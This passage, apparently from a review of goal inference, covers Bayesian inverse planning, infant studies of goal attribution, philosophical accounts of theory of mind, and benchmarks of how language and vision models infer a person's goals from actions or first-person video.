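An earlier method picked a starting place, simulated a person walking to a goal, and kept the simulation only if it passed through the place in the picture. Most didn't, so the method used more than 300,000 simulations per goal in a grid of 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues start from the place in the picture, here the fridge, so every simulation passes through it and none is discarded for missing it. Their algorithm simulates the cook's future steps from the fridge to the goal. It also traces past steps backwards from the fridge,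 favouring those that someone with that goal would probably have taken. It stops going back at a random point, and adjusts the weights to allow for this.

These techniques come from computer graphics. A program that draws a realistic room traces light backward from the camera instead of following light from every lamp, which might never reach the camera.

The algorithm also gives shorter routes more weight because it treats every point along the way as equally likely, as Zhang and colleagues' method for recognising menus does.

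In one of Chandra and colleagues' tasks, someone was spelling a word with blocks when a fire alarm went off, and the observer had to infer the word and which blocks the person had touched from the blocks left behind. The algorithm's answers correlated strongly with those of 200 participants across this task and two that involved collecting gems. Chandra and colleagues say that ten samples per goal are nearly enough for the answers to stabilize. That is reasonable for the simple grid, where using ten samples instead of 1,000 shifted only 3 to 5 percent of the probability. The figure was 11 to 16 percent with locked doors and keys, and 36 percent in the block task, where ten samples often gave a rather different answer.

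This method reduces the work of testing each goal, but it still tests every goal on a list. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest sampling goals as well. An observer who walks in on a half-made dinner probably needs to think of a few dishes from the peelings and the pot, then imagine a few ways the cook could have got to this point while making each.

### From words to kitchens

The letters in Block Words narrow down the goal more than the steps in cooking do. Few English words end in "-ink", so an observer who sees those three letters has a short list of completions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) notes that chopping vegetables, boiling water and mixing ingredients are steps in many recipes. A model that proposes only two recipes after seeing someone boil water will often miss the right one.

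In Zhang and colleagues' work with simulated menus, the program kept at most five candidate menus, and on average about three still fitted the cook's actions late in the meal. An observer with room for only two hypotheses would often have to drop a menu that nothing had ruled out.

The letters also have to end up in a fixed order, whereas a cook can often add the carrots before or after the onions. Participants saw every move, and they knew that the person was spelling one word at a time and that every move was part of the task. A cook may make soup and tea at the same time, and may move a newspaper for an unrelated reason. Participants had no list of possible words, but one existed, so the researchers could compare the model with exact inference. There is no complete list of dishes, because a cook can invent a new one.

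The basic idea could still work for cooking. People who cook know that some steps go together, and they could use this knowledge to think of possible dishes, just as they think of completions for a partial word. A combination of subgoals would narrow the possibilities more than any one of them, so carrots, onions and a pot of water might serve the same purpose as "ink". An observer would also need to know the cuisine. Most adults know thousands of words in their own language, but few could name ten Georgian soups, so most would struggle to propose dishes while watching a Georgian cook.

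Siegel's Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains* (2025), studied a setting closer to this one. He built a cooking task called Recipe-Graph and found that people's predictions of a person's goal correlated with those of Bayesian models. This gives some support to the idea that people judge dishes by how well they fit the evidence, but the correlation can't show how the dishes came to mind. Shah and colleagues' experiments with falling blocks have a similar limitation, because the researchers supplied the possible structures.

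Other recent research has used the approach to build better programs. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, reports that SIPS can handle hundreds of possible goals faster than people act. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model suggests what someone might be thinking and Bayesian inverse planning tests the suggestions. A language model's training text covers far more dishes than any guest has read about, so it could suggest goals in an unfamiliar kitchen. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) applies a related idea to robots that help people. But AutoToM's suggestions are sometimes irrelevant, and its probability estimates can be inaccurate when several suggestions are similar, as soup, stew and stock would be.

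None of this replicates the open-ended Block Words experiment, and there doesn't seem to be a published replication yet. A direct test in a kitchen would show people unedited videos of cooks and let them name any dish at any time. Some of the cooks would need to take the eggs out only to reach the carrots, so that researchers could see which viewers were still guessing pancakes a minute later.

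## Whether attributing a goal means attributing a mind

A viewer who says that a cook is making pancakes may or may not be saying something about the cook's mind. Suppose someone asks why the cook is cutting a carrot. "To make soup" and "because she wants soup" both seem like good answers, but the first refers to a result that comes after the cutting, and the second to a state of mind that came before it. Csibra and Gergely (1998) draw the same distinction in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, using the chicken that crossed the road either to get to the other side or because it wanted to be there.

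"She is making soup" could describe what a cook wants, or only what her cutting is for. People say a bread machine is making bread without supposing it wants bread. Saying what someone wants requires *theory of mind*, the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Much of the evidence on whether people can attribute goals without theory of mind comes from infants, who recognize goals long before they can talk about anyone's beliefs.

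### What infants expect

In 1998, Amanda Woodward tested whether infants who see someone reach for a toy pay more attention to the toy or to the movement. Infants watched a person repeatedly reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left with a ball on the right, until the infants lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys, and the person reached either for the ball, now in the bear's old place, or for the bear in its new place. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports that infants of six and nine months looked longer when the person reached for the ball. Infants tend to look longer at new or unexpected events, so a new toy seems to have mattered more to them than a new path. Nine-month-olds did not respond this way when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy.

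Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested whether infants expect others to be efficient. Infants watched a small circle jump over a block to reach a large circle. Once the block was no longer in the way, the small circle either made the same jump or went straight to the large one. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times. Baker and colleagues describe a control group who had seen the circle jump with nothing in its way from the start. These infants looked equally long at both movements, perhaps because they had no reason to think the circle was taking the shortest route.

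Effort can also show how much someone values a goal. For example, a cook who goes out in the rain for basil but won't cross the kitchen for parsley probably cares more about the basil. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants reason like this. In the first experiment, an animated character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium barrier for it. For another target, the character jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one.

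Liu and colleagues model the character as maximising its utility, U:

U = R − C

R is the reward, or how much the character values the target, and C is the cost of getting there. If the character goes only when the reward is greater than the cost, its choices put the rewards and costs in order:

C(low) < R(first target) < C(medium) < R(second target) < C(high)

The character made more effort to reach the second target, so it must value that target more, even though it reached both equally often. The infants then saw the character standing between the two targets on flat ground, where both took the same effort to reach. They looked longer when it chose the target it had made less effort for. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps.

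| Obstacle | Infants | Average looking time, less valued target | Average looking time, more valued target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps of different steepness | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps of different widths | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

Looking times varied widely between infants, with a standard deviation of about 14 seconds, so these averages don't show that every infant made the inference. But the three obstacles rule out several simpler explanations. The ramps removed differences in distance and speed, for instance, and crossing a wider gap didn't take the character any higher. Liu and colleagues conclude that infants have an abstract idea of cost. They leave open whether that cost is how tiring an action feels or how much physical force it takes.

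### Purpose without a mind

None of these infants needed to think that the circle believed anything. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, propose that one-year-olds take a *teleological stance*, explaining actions by purpose alone. On their account, an outcome explains an action if the action is the most sensible way to bring it about within the constraints of the situation. An infant can explain the circle's jump using the circle, the block and the place where the circle ends up. All three are part of the world as the infant sees it, or as it soon will be.

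The title of the 1995 paper refers to the "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. By 1998, Csibra and Gergely were explaining the same result without beliefs or desires, so the looking times are consistent with both explanations.

In Csibra and Gergely's account, adults still use the teleological stance but can also attribute the outcome to the person as a desire and the constraints as beliefs. They compare this further step to introducing imaginary numbers so that negative numbers can have square roots. We don't usually need imaginary numbers for ordinary sums, just as an observer watching a cook walk around a table doesn't usually need to think about whether the cook believes the table is there.

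A richer reading is that infants already attribute desires, and that "to make soup" is short for "because she wants soup". This would explain why adults move so easily between the two kinds of explanation, without supposing that children start with one system and later build another. The experiment with barriers also gives it some support. Infants seemed to treat a target's value as belonging to the character and to expect the character to act on it in a new situation, which is close to attributing a preference. Csibra and Gergely acknowledge that they can't rule this reading out. Their main objection is that it requires infants to understand mental representation, and they knew of no other evidence that infants do so at such an early age.

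Csibra and Gergely also suggested a way to test whether explaining by purpose is a shortened form of mind-reading. Children with autism often have difficulty with tasks that require them to attribute beliefs. If explaining by purpose is mind-reading in a shortened form, these children should also have trouble with tasks like the one with the jumping circle. Csibra and Gergely expected the children to pass, but nobody had run the test when they wrote.

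A simpler explanation is that infants have only learned which actions go with which effects. If a hand has taken the bear several times, they expect it to take the bear again. This explanation requires only an ability that infants clearly have, and it accounts for Woodward's basic result. But Woodward argues in a later review that repeated contact between hand and toy doesn't easily explain the pattern, because infants respond differently depending on whether the moving object seems alive and whether its action seems to have a goal.

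The jumping circle is harder to explain on this reading, because an infant who had learned only that the circle jumps should have found the straight path more surprising. In another experiment that Baker and colleagues describe, infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most of the infants who had seen her do this with her hands free used their own heads. Only a few of those who had seen her holding a blanket around herself did so, and the rest used their hands. Every infant had seen the same action produce the same light, so the difference must come from how they interpreted the adult's situation.

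Infants might have learned a more general rule, such as "things go straight unless something blocks them", and with enough rules like this the leaner reading could fit almost any result. The teleological account is more convincing because a single principle covers barriers, ramps, gaps and blankets. It also doesn't assume that infants know other people have beliefs.

### The wrong jar

Knowing a cook's goal is not enough to predict what the cook will do when the cook is wrong about the kitchen. Suppose a cook is making a cake and keeps sugar in a labelled jar. While the cook is out, a flatmate moves the sugar to a tin in the cupboard and fills the jar with salt. A friend sees this happen, and then the cook comes back.

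If the friend considers only the goal and the real kitchen, they should expect the cook to go to the tin, because the salt in the jar would ruin the batter and starting again would make the jar route ten steps longer. With a β of 1, the cost formula gives the jar a probability of about 0.000045. But the cook believes the jar holds sugar, and it is two steps closer than the tin, so under that belief its probability is 0.88. The goal and the assumption of efficiency are the same in both calculations. To predict the cook correctly, the friend has to apply the formula to the kitchen as the cook believes it to be.

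*From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (Uchiyama, 2026) uses this kind of case to separate goal attribution from theory of mind, since simple goal attribution fails when someone acts on a false belief. But whether it fails depends on what the observer knows. A second friend who hadn't seen the swap would correctly expect the cook to use the jar, without thinking about anyone's beliefs. People in the same kitchen mostly share the same beliefs about it, so an observer can usually predict what someone will do from their goals alone.

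False beliefs can make a goal harder to infer. Csibra and Gergely imagine an observer who thinks someone is making instant coffee and then sees them reach for a box of tea bags. The person may want tea after all, or may want coffee and be wrong about what is in the box. To choose between these explanations, the observer has to consider the goal and the belief together.

An observer who understands beliefs can also help in more ways. Someone who thinks only about purposes could stop the cook by hiding the jar, but would have no reason to say "that's salt", because the point of saying it is to change what the cook believes.

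It is unclear when children first understand false beliefs. Meltzoff (1995) describes a growing consensus that at about three to five years old, they begin to think of minds as representing the world. Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, mentions later evidence that children understand false beliefs at 15 months, but other researchers have had mixed success in repeating such results. On either timetable, infants see goals at an age when there is not yet good evidence that they understand false beliefs.

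Sometimes, however, an observer needs a fact about the world, rather than a guess about the person's beliefs, to make sense of a puzzling action. In Uchiyama's example, someone who has never heard of a postal service watches a person post a letter. Speculating about the person's beliefs won't help much, because the observer doesn't know that letters get collected and delivered. Likewise, a guest who sees a cook bury a jar of cabbage in the garden may need to learn about fermentation to understand why.

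### Theory and simulation

Theory and simulation accounts differ on how the friend works out what the cook will do with the jar. According to *theory* accounts, people have unspoken knowledge of general laws about minds, such as that people expect to find things where they left them, and the friend applies that law to the cook and the sugar. According to *simulation* accounts, the friend pretends to have the cook's beliefs and desires, decides what to do without acting on the decision, and expects the cook to do the same thing the friend decided on.

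Simulation lets the friend draw on their own experience. If the cook runs out of eggs, a friend relying on a theory would need laws about what cooks do without eggs, late at night, with half a banana in the bowl. A friend who bakes can consider what they would do. In research that Csibra and Gergely review, infants were more likely to see a goal in an action they could perform themselves, and even very young infants could use new experience of getting hold of something to interpret similar actions by others.

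But simulation is reliable only if the observer and the other person are alike in relevant ways. The ten-month-olds in the experiments with barriers and gaps couldn't jump over anything themselves. Woo has studied how infants understand reaches they can't yet make, and likewise concludes that infants can infer the goals of reaches. Results like these are easier to explain if infants know something general about how others act. They don't prove that infants have a theory in the full sense, because the infants could be drawing on their own experience of effort, such as lifting an arm.

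To simulate the cook with the jar, the friend must also set aside their own knowledge. Otherwise, the friend will imagine going to the tin. A friend who relied on a theory would also have to keep the cook's belief separate from their own, but the theory itself would include the fact that the cook hadn't seen the swap.

An observer could use both methods. In Gershman and colleagues' commuting experiments, for example, participants seem to have relied more on a theory, because they expected a longer routine to matter more only when the instructions mentioned habit. Someone predicting how a fellow baker will replace an egg may rely more on imagination.

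### Motor resonance

A more physical version of simulation relies on mirror neurons, which respond both when we perform an act and when we see someone else perform it. In this account, the observer's motor system *resonates* with the other person's by partly reproducing their movement, which lets the observer directly grasp what the movement is for. Gallese (2009) argues that this bodily resonance is more basic than reasoning about beliefs and desires.

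Watching other people engages the motor system. Jacob describes an experiment in which seeing hand actions made the observer's corresponding muscles more ready to respond. In another, people's motor areas responded more to a person silently speaking than to a dog barking, which suggests the response depends partly on whether the observer could perform the action.

Jacob and Jeannerod (2005) object in *The motor theory of social cognition* that one movement can serve different intentions. They imagine Dr Jekyll, a surgeon who removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients, and Mr Hyde, the same man, who makes the same cuts in conscious victims because he enjoys their pain. An observer who reproduced the movements perfectly would still not know whether they were Jekyll's or Hyde's. Similarly, a cook who salts a cake out of spite may move exactly like one who thinks the salt is sugar. The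 Jekyll and Hyde example slightly overstates how little movements reveal, since observers in the grasping experiment could tell drinking from pouring about three quarters of the time. But the objection holds whenever the movements match, and a small difference in grip won't show whether someone is making soup or stock.

Researchers who favour resonance answered with recordings from monkeys that watched an experimenter grasp something either to eat it or to put it in a container. About two thirds of the recorded mirror neurons responded differently depending on which came next. Jacob replies that the monkeys could see whether the object was food and whether there was a container. Other parts of the brain might have identified the goal from these cues before the mirror neurons responded to it. He proposes that mirror neurons help predict the next movement once the observer has identified the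 goal.

Jacob and Jeannerod also argue that resonance isn't necessary, and evidence from brain damage supports them. Some patients can no longer use tools correctly but still recognise what other people are doing with tools, while others can use tools but have trouble recognising their use. Hickok, in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding in Monkeys and Humans*, concludes that no data from monkeys directly test the theory, and that the human evidence is strongly against it. Resonance may still help people to follow or copy a movement, but it looks like a poor explanation of how they infer a goal.

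### Seeing an intention

Some philosophers reject both theory and simulation, and hold that people can directly perceive an intention in what someone does. Zahavi, in *Empathy and direct social perception*, traces many of their arguments to phenomenologists such as Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who studied the structure of experience. The view fits the experience of watching a cook. Most people who see the cook's hand go towards the salt see someone reaching for it, and aren't aware of first seeing a moving hand and then working out why it moved.

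People are poor judges of how their own perception works. For example, the visual system uses the assumption that light comes from above to decide whether a surface bulges out or curves in, and nobody notices this happening. Inferring an intention could feel just as immediate, even if it seems like seeing the intention directly. Jekyll and Hyde, who make the same movement with different intentions, are also a problem for the view that people see intentions directly, because an observer can't tell the two intentions apart from the movement alone.

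A defender of direct perception could reply that people perceive the whole scene and not just a movement. That would account for the tea-table experiment, where identical grasps looked like drinking or clearing up depending on the objects around them. It might also account for Jekyll and Hyde, if the observer could see whether the patient was awake. But it doesn't explain how the observer gets from an empty mug and some crumbs to "clearing up". Inverse planning is one possible explanation. If it is right, people might seem to themselves to perceive intentions directly while their brains do something like inference.

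### Treating something as rational

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the *intentional stance* as a way to predict behaviour. Baker and colleagues describe it as treating something as a rational agent whose beliefs, desires or other mental states govern its behaviour. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe and want, then predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and desires. Unlike the teleological stance, this can account for the cook with the wrong jar, because the cook ought to believe that the jar still holds sugar.

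One of Dennett's favourite examples is a chess computer. Few players could predict its moves from its circuits, but players can often predict them by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. He held that if this strategy predicts something's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, there is no deeper fact about whether the thing really has beliefs. On his view, we don't have to look for a belief about sugar somewhere in the cook's brain.

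Critics doubt that successful prediction is enough. A viewer of Heider and Simmel's film could predict fairly well by assuming that the large triangle wants to catch the disc, but the triangle was a piece of cardboard that somebody was moving. Dennett could answer that the predictions would fail outside the film, since the cardboard wouldn't find its own way round a new obstacle. That answer works for cardboard, but not for two things that behave alike in every situation and work differently inside. Dennett would say that both have beliefs. Someone who thinks that beliefs depend on what goes on inside would disagree, and watching the two things for longer can't settle the disagreement.

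An observer in the kitchen can use the stance without deciding whether "the cook believes there is sugar in the jar" describes something in the cook's head or a pattern in what the cook does. In either case, the observer predicts that the cook will reach for the jar.

### Goals and experiences

When something seems to have goals, people sometimes take this as a sign that it also has experiences, such as pleasure or pain. This is poor evidence, because people see goals so easily. Nearly all of Heider and Simmel's viewers saw cardboard shapes as living beings. Jacob cites a study in which 12-month-olds saw one shape seem to help a circle up a slope and another seem to hinder it, and preferred the one that helped. Uchiyama notes that people also find purposes in objects such as wrenches and clouds.

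Seeing a goal in something's movement is weak evidence that it has experiences. Suppose people would see goals in every creature that has experiences, and in 97 percent of things that have none but move like the shapes in Heider and Simmel's film. By Bayes' rule, seeing a goal would then multiply the odds of experience by 1 / 0.97, or about 1.03, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 51 percent. The film is an extreme case, because Heider and Simmel designed the movements to look purposeful, and fewer people would see goals in shapes that drifted at random. Still, it shows that people see goals in certain kinds of movement whether or not the thing moving has experiences.

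Attributing a belief to something isn't much better evidence that it has experiences than attributing a goal to it, since a viewer can easily say that the triangle thinks the disc is hiding in the house. An observer would need another kind of evidence, such as whether the thing has anything like a nervous system. The absence of a visible goal is also weak evidence that something has no experiences. A cook asleep at the kitchen table shows no goal that an observer could infer, but may be having a vivid dream.

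## How well language and vision models infer goals

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text, including more recipes than any cook could read. That might help it work out what a cook is making, but how well it does depends on the task. Picking soup from a short list of dishes is easier than naming it without a list. A model that works from a video, rather than a written record of the cook's actions, also has to recognise those actions.

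### Choosing from a list

In a May 2026 paper, Gusmão and colleagues tested language models on the same four sets of problems as the landmark method, which scores each goal by how many of its necessary steps have appeared. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), GPT-OSS-20B (2025) and GPT-5.4 (2026), and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B (2026). The problems involved stacking blocks, activities on a campus, deliveries by truck and robots working at a dock.

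Gusmão and colleagues gave each model a formal description of the possible actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and between 10 and 100 percent of the person's actions. The models got no worked examples or extra training, which makes this a *zero-shot* test. Each model scored every goal, and its answer was the goal or goals with the highest score. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal.

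This rule favours models that name many goals. With 10 percent of the actions visible, GPT-OSS named 4.9 goals on average out of about 14. Someone who picked that many at random would include the true goal about a third of the time. Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report *precision*, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals in it. This is the chance of being right if the model picked one of its tied goals at random.

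| Method | True goal included, 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | 100% seen | Precision, 10% seen | 50% seen | 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% | 39% | 64% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS | 67% | 77% | 97% | 28% | 54% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 15% | 32% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3% | 7% | 25% | 3% | 6% | 24% |

When they saw the fewest actions, GPT-OSS included the true goal among its guesses much more often than the landmark method did, but its precision was lower. GPT-OSS had higher precision than the landmark method only when it saw every action. GPT-5.4 included the true goal less often with 30 percent of the actions (37 percent of the time) than with 10 percent, mainly because it named an average of two goals instead of 4.6. Its precision rose from 15 to 22 percent.

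GPT-4o hardly benefited from more evidence. In the campus problems, which had only two candidate goals, its answers always included the correct one, however few actions it saw. Gusmão and colleagues suggest that general knowledge was enough for such a simple setting. But with 10 percent of the actions, GPT-4o named 1.9 goals on average, and its precision was 53 percent, about the same as guessing at random. Qwen often returned no answer, so its scores are a poor measure of how well it infers goals.

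### Errors in the models' explanations

The models also had to explain their scores. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, when several did. In others, it identified a relevant fact but ignored it when scoring. It also tended to favour whichever goal came first in the list.

GPT-5.4 reasoned better about missing steps than GPT-OSS. In one problem, it combined two of the three visible actions to conclude that one block was on top of another, then chose the only goal that included this. But in another problem, it saw every action and still got the final stack of ten blocks wrong. GPT-OSS usually worked out what the visible actions had achieved and looked for a goal that matched. This fails when the person is only partway through. For example, if a cook has only chopped the carrots for a meal, this method would conclude that the goal is a bowl of chopped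 carrots.

These explanations may not show how the models arrived at their scores, because the instructions asked for the scores first. That order may also have affected the scores. A language model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, so unless it reasons beforehand, it has to score the goals before working anything out. GPT-OSS averaged about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and about 900 for GPT-4o. Most of the extra text was presumably reasoning, which would help explain how GPT-OSS, a small model, did better than the newer and more capable GPT-5.4. Gusmão and colleagues suggest testing whether the scores improve when the reasoning comes first.

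The instructions also didn't say that actions might be missing. Gusmão and colleagues used problems with actions removed at random, so the remaining sequence often looked impossible. For this reason, Qwen once refused to answer and GPT-OSS once gave every goal the same score. A person who read that a cook drained pasta, with no mention of boiling it, would probably assume that the record had a gap. GPT-5.4 improved most, from 55 to 79 percent, between seeing 70 percent of the actions and seeing all of them. Part of that improvement may have come from the complete sequence making sense.

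No one seems to have published a rerun with later models. The results are evidence about these four models with these instructions, and a simple change to the instructions might improve performance.

### Goals in first-person video

In *EgoToM*, Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) tested models on videos from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. The test has 351 questions about the wearer's goal at a particular moment, 334 about their beliefs and 354 about their next actions.

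A language model, GPT-4 Turbo (2024), wrote the questions from people's descriptions of what happened in each video. It based the correct answers on what the wearer did after the chosen moment, and the wrong answers only on what had happened before it. The researchers then removed questions that language models could usually answer without the video, and checked the rest by hand.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Only ToM*, later gave the test to more models. The table combines results from both studies:

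| Observer | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, last 30 seconds of video | 88% | 72% | 78% |
| People, last 5 seconds of video | 89% | 71% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 87% | 36% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 86% | 47% | 40% |
| VideoLLaMA2-72B (2024) | 85% | 46% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 83% | 45% | 42% |
| CogVLM2 (2024) | 73% | 39% | 36% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 69% | 20% | 23% |
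| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B (2024) | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Guessing | 33% | 25% | 25% |

The best models came close to people on goals but were far behind on beliefs and actions. The human scores come from 225 questions answered by only four people at Meta, where the test was developed. If a third of those questions were about goals, a difference of one or two points between people and the best models is too small to be meaningful. The gaps of 25 points or more on beliefs and actions are too large to attribute to the small sample.

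However, the questions about beliefs and actions were harder by design. The wrong options in these questions had to fit the wearer's true goal, while those in the questions about goals only had to be plausible. It is easier to tell whether a cook is making soup or jam than whether a cook making soup will add salt or stock next. People also scored lower on these questions, though their scores fell much less than the models' did.

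Li and colleagues note that the last few frames sometimes showed the start of the next action. This may have given people another advantage, because they saw continuous video while the models in the table saw between 8 and 24 still frames. A model given 20 frames from five minutes of cooking gets one about every 15 seconds, so it could easily miss the cook opening the salt. *EgoIntent*, a 2026 benchmark, is designed to test models on small steps before their outcome is shown.

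Nobody asked the camera wearers what they wanted or believed, which matters more for beliefs than for goals. A video that ends with a bowl of soup is good evidence that the cook wanted soup. But if a cook adds salt, GPT-4 Turbo might write that the cook believes the soup is bland, when the cook is only following a recipe.

Showing people 30 seconds of video instead of five didn't improve their scores. Li and colleagues suggest that people may need very little video, or that the extra footage distracted them. The list of answers may also have helped with questions about goals, because five seconds of someone tying up wheat can be enough to choose between three possible goals but not always enough to think of the right one.

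### Naming a goal without a list

Liu and colleagues also asked models to answer the EgoToM questions in their own words. Gemini 2.5 Flash had chosen the right goal from a list 86 percent of the time. Of the answers it wrote itself, 76 percent were correct and 35 percent were informative, but only 20 percent were both. If someone is holding a ladle, "to finish preparing the food" is almost certainly correct, but a helper couldn't tell from it what to fetch.

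Gemini's answers about beliefs were nearly always informative but correct only 28 percent of the time. The models were therefore vague mostly about goals, perhaps because people can describe a goal at many levels, from filling a pot to feeding the guests.

A lack of information only partly explains this vagueness. Liu and colleagues developed a method that adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers, to make it rely more on the video and to push it towards patterns associated with correct answers. With this method, 46 percent of Qwen2.5-VL's answers about goals were informative, up from 14 percent, and 78 percent were correct, up from 76 percent. The model could evidently be much more specific without making more mistakes. But they set up the method using 30 percent of the questions from the same test, so the improvement may partly come from fitting the model's answers to the kind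 that score well on that test.

Two copies of another language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded each answer, and Liu and colleagues accepted a grade only when the two matched. Three volunteers checked the grades and mostly agreed with them. No people took the open-ended version of the test, so we can't tell how specific their answers would have been.

A larger study of goals, *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), found a similar difference between choosing a goal from a list and naming one. Devices such as smart glasses could help more easily if users didn't have to say what they wanted. The researchers recorded 29 hours of data from 348 people, with a known goal for each recording. People chose the right goal from a list 93 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the best model. When the models had to name goals themselves, their answers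 were relevant only 55 percent of the time. Larger models did better. Sound and other context helped the models when it was relevant and did little harm when it wasn't.

Later models may do better at both tasks, but models still had difficulty with video in recent tests. *EgoProx* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) on first-person video and found that it often gave answers that sounded reasonable but were wrong about where things were. GPT-5 also didn't reliably connect signs of a person's intention to what the person was about to do. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, made these connections consistently after training on questions about intentions, which suggests the problem is partly a lack of suitable training. This comparison only describes selected examples, though, so it doesn't show how large the difference is.

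### Learning from people's routes

A program can also learn to infer goals from records of behaviour, with little text and no pictures. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained one on simulated people walking to 24 places, such as places to eat or attend a class. Each walker had lasting preferences and some beliefs about which places were open. Every place was in fact open, but a walker who believed a café was closed would go somewhere else.

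The program learned from 2,040 walks by 15 walkers. To predict where a walker is going, it uses 10 of that walker's earlier walks, 5 recent ones and the route so far. It first estimates what the walker likes and which places the walker believes are open, then predicts the destination from these estimates and the current route.

The program picked the right destination 14 percent of the time after seeing the first tenth of the route, 36 percent after half and 59 percent after nine tenths. Guessing would be right about 4 percent of the time. After the whole route, accuracy fell slightly to 56 percent. Doering and colleagues explain that the program averages over every step, which reduces the influence of the last one, and that it has no signal that the walk is over.

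The program and inverse planning, which assumes that people take nearly the shortest route, were about equally accurate halfway through the route, at 36 and 35 percent. Inverse planning was better after nine tenths of the route (68 percent) and much better at the end (93 percent). The comparison favours inverse planning because the simulated walkers took nearly the shortest route. With new walkers, inverse planning was ahead at the halfway point too, by 40 to 36 percent.

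More unusually, researchers can change the program's estimate of what a walker wants or believes and see how its prediction changes. When Doering and colleagues replaced a walker's preferences with a strong preference for another type of place, the predicted probability of that type rose by about 34 percentage points. When they specified that the walker believed the destination was closed, the destination's probability fell by only about two points.

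They also ran the simulation with the changed preference or belief to see where the walker would go. The program's new first choice matched that destination between 6 and 22 percent of the time, depending on the test. A version of the program that didn't estimate beliefs predicted destinations about as well as the full version. This suggests that the program learned useful estimates of what these walkers wanted, but much weaker estimates of what they believed.

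### Combining a language model with inverse planning

Researchers usually write the description that inverse planning needs by hand. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, have a language model write it instead. Their system, LIRAS, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads an explanation of the situation and writes a formal list of objects, actions and effects.
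2. It writes a description of the person, including the possible goals and what the person can see.
3. It converts each picture into the same formal terms, and the system works out which actions would lead from one picture to the next.
4. An extended version of SIPS, the particle filter described earlier, calculates how probable each goal or belief is.

A system could use a language model to list the actions possible in a kitchen and a planner to infer a cook's goal from that list. If an observer told the system "the stove is broken", the language model would leave out boiling on the stove. The planner would then find that a cook filling the kettle could be making soup, without anyone rewriting the program.

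Ying and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small model that can also interpret images, for the first three steps. They compared LIRAS with Gemini alone, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 (2025), which reasons before answering. One test involved a student looking for a food truck, and another an astronaut crossing different kinds of ground. The rest used Doors, Keys & Gems, the maze in which a player needs keys to reach a gem, sometimes with changed rules. The table shows how closely each system's answers correlated with people's average judgements:

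| What people judged | LIRAS | o3 | Gemini alone | Gemini with LIRAS's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Student's desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Value of astronaut's packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Effort of crossing the ground | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Goal, usual rules | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Goal, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
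| Goal, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Goal, keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.12 | −0.11 |
| Goal, two players cooperating | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

The most informative results are in the last column, where Gemini answered the question itself from the description it had written for LIRAS, instead of passing the description to the inference program. Its answers were much less like people's than the full system's. Gemini could therefore describe these situations well enough for inverse planning, but couldn't draw the right conclusions from its own description.

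A stronger model might not need LIRAS's help. The model o3 scored slightly higher than LIRAS on three of the nine measures and was almost level on a fourth, though these differences are within the margin of error. The paper's abstract says that LIRAS did better than the other models in every setting. Ying and colleagues didn't test o3 with LIRAS's description or use o3 to write one.

In the maze, LIRAS outperformed o3 most clearly when keys were reusable. In one example, the player passes some nearby keys and heads for one farther away. If each key opens a single door, this suggests the player wants gem B, because someone going for the other gems would have taken the nearer keys. But if a key opens every door of its colour, the key the player is heading for could also be used to reach gem A. People who were told that keys were reusable rated A and B almost equally likely, as did LIRAS, but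 the other models still rated B more likely.

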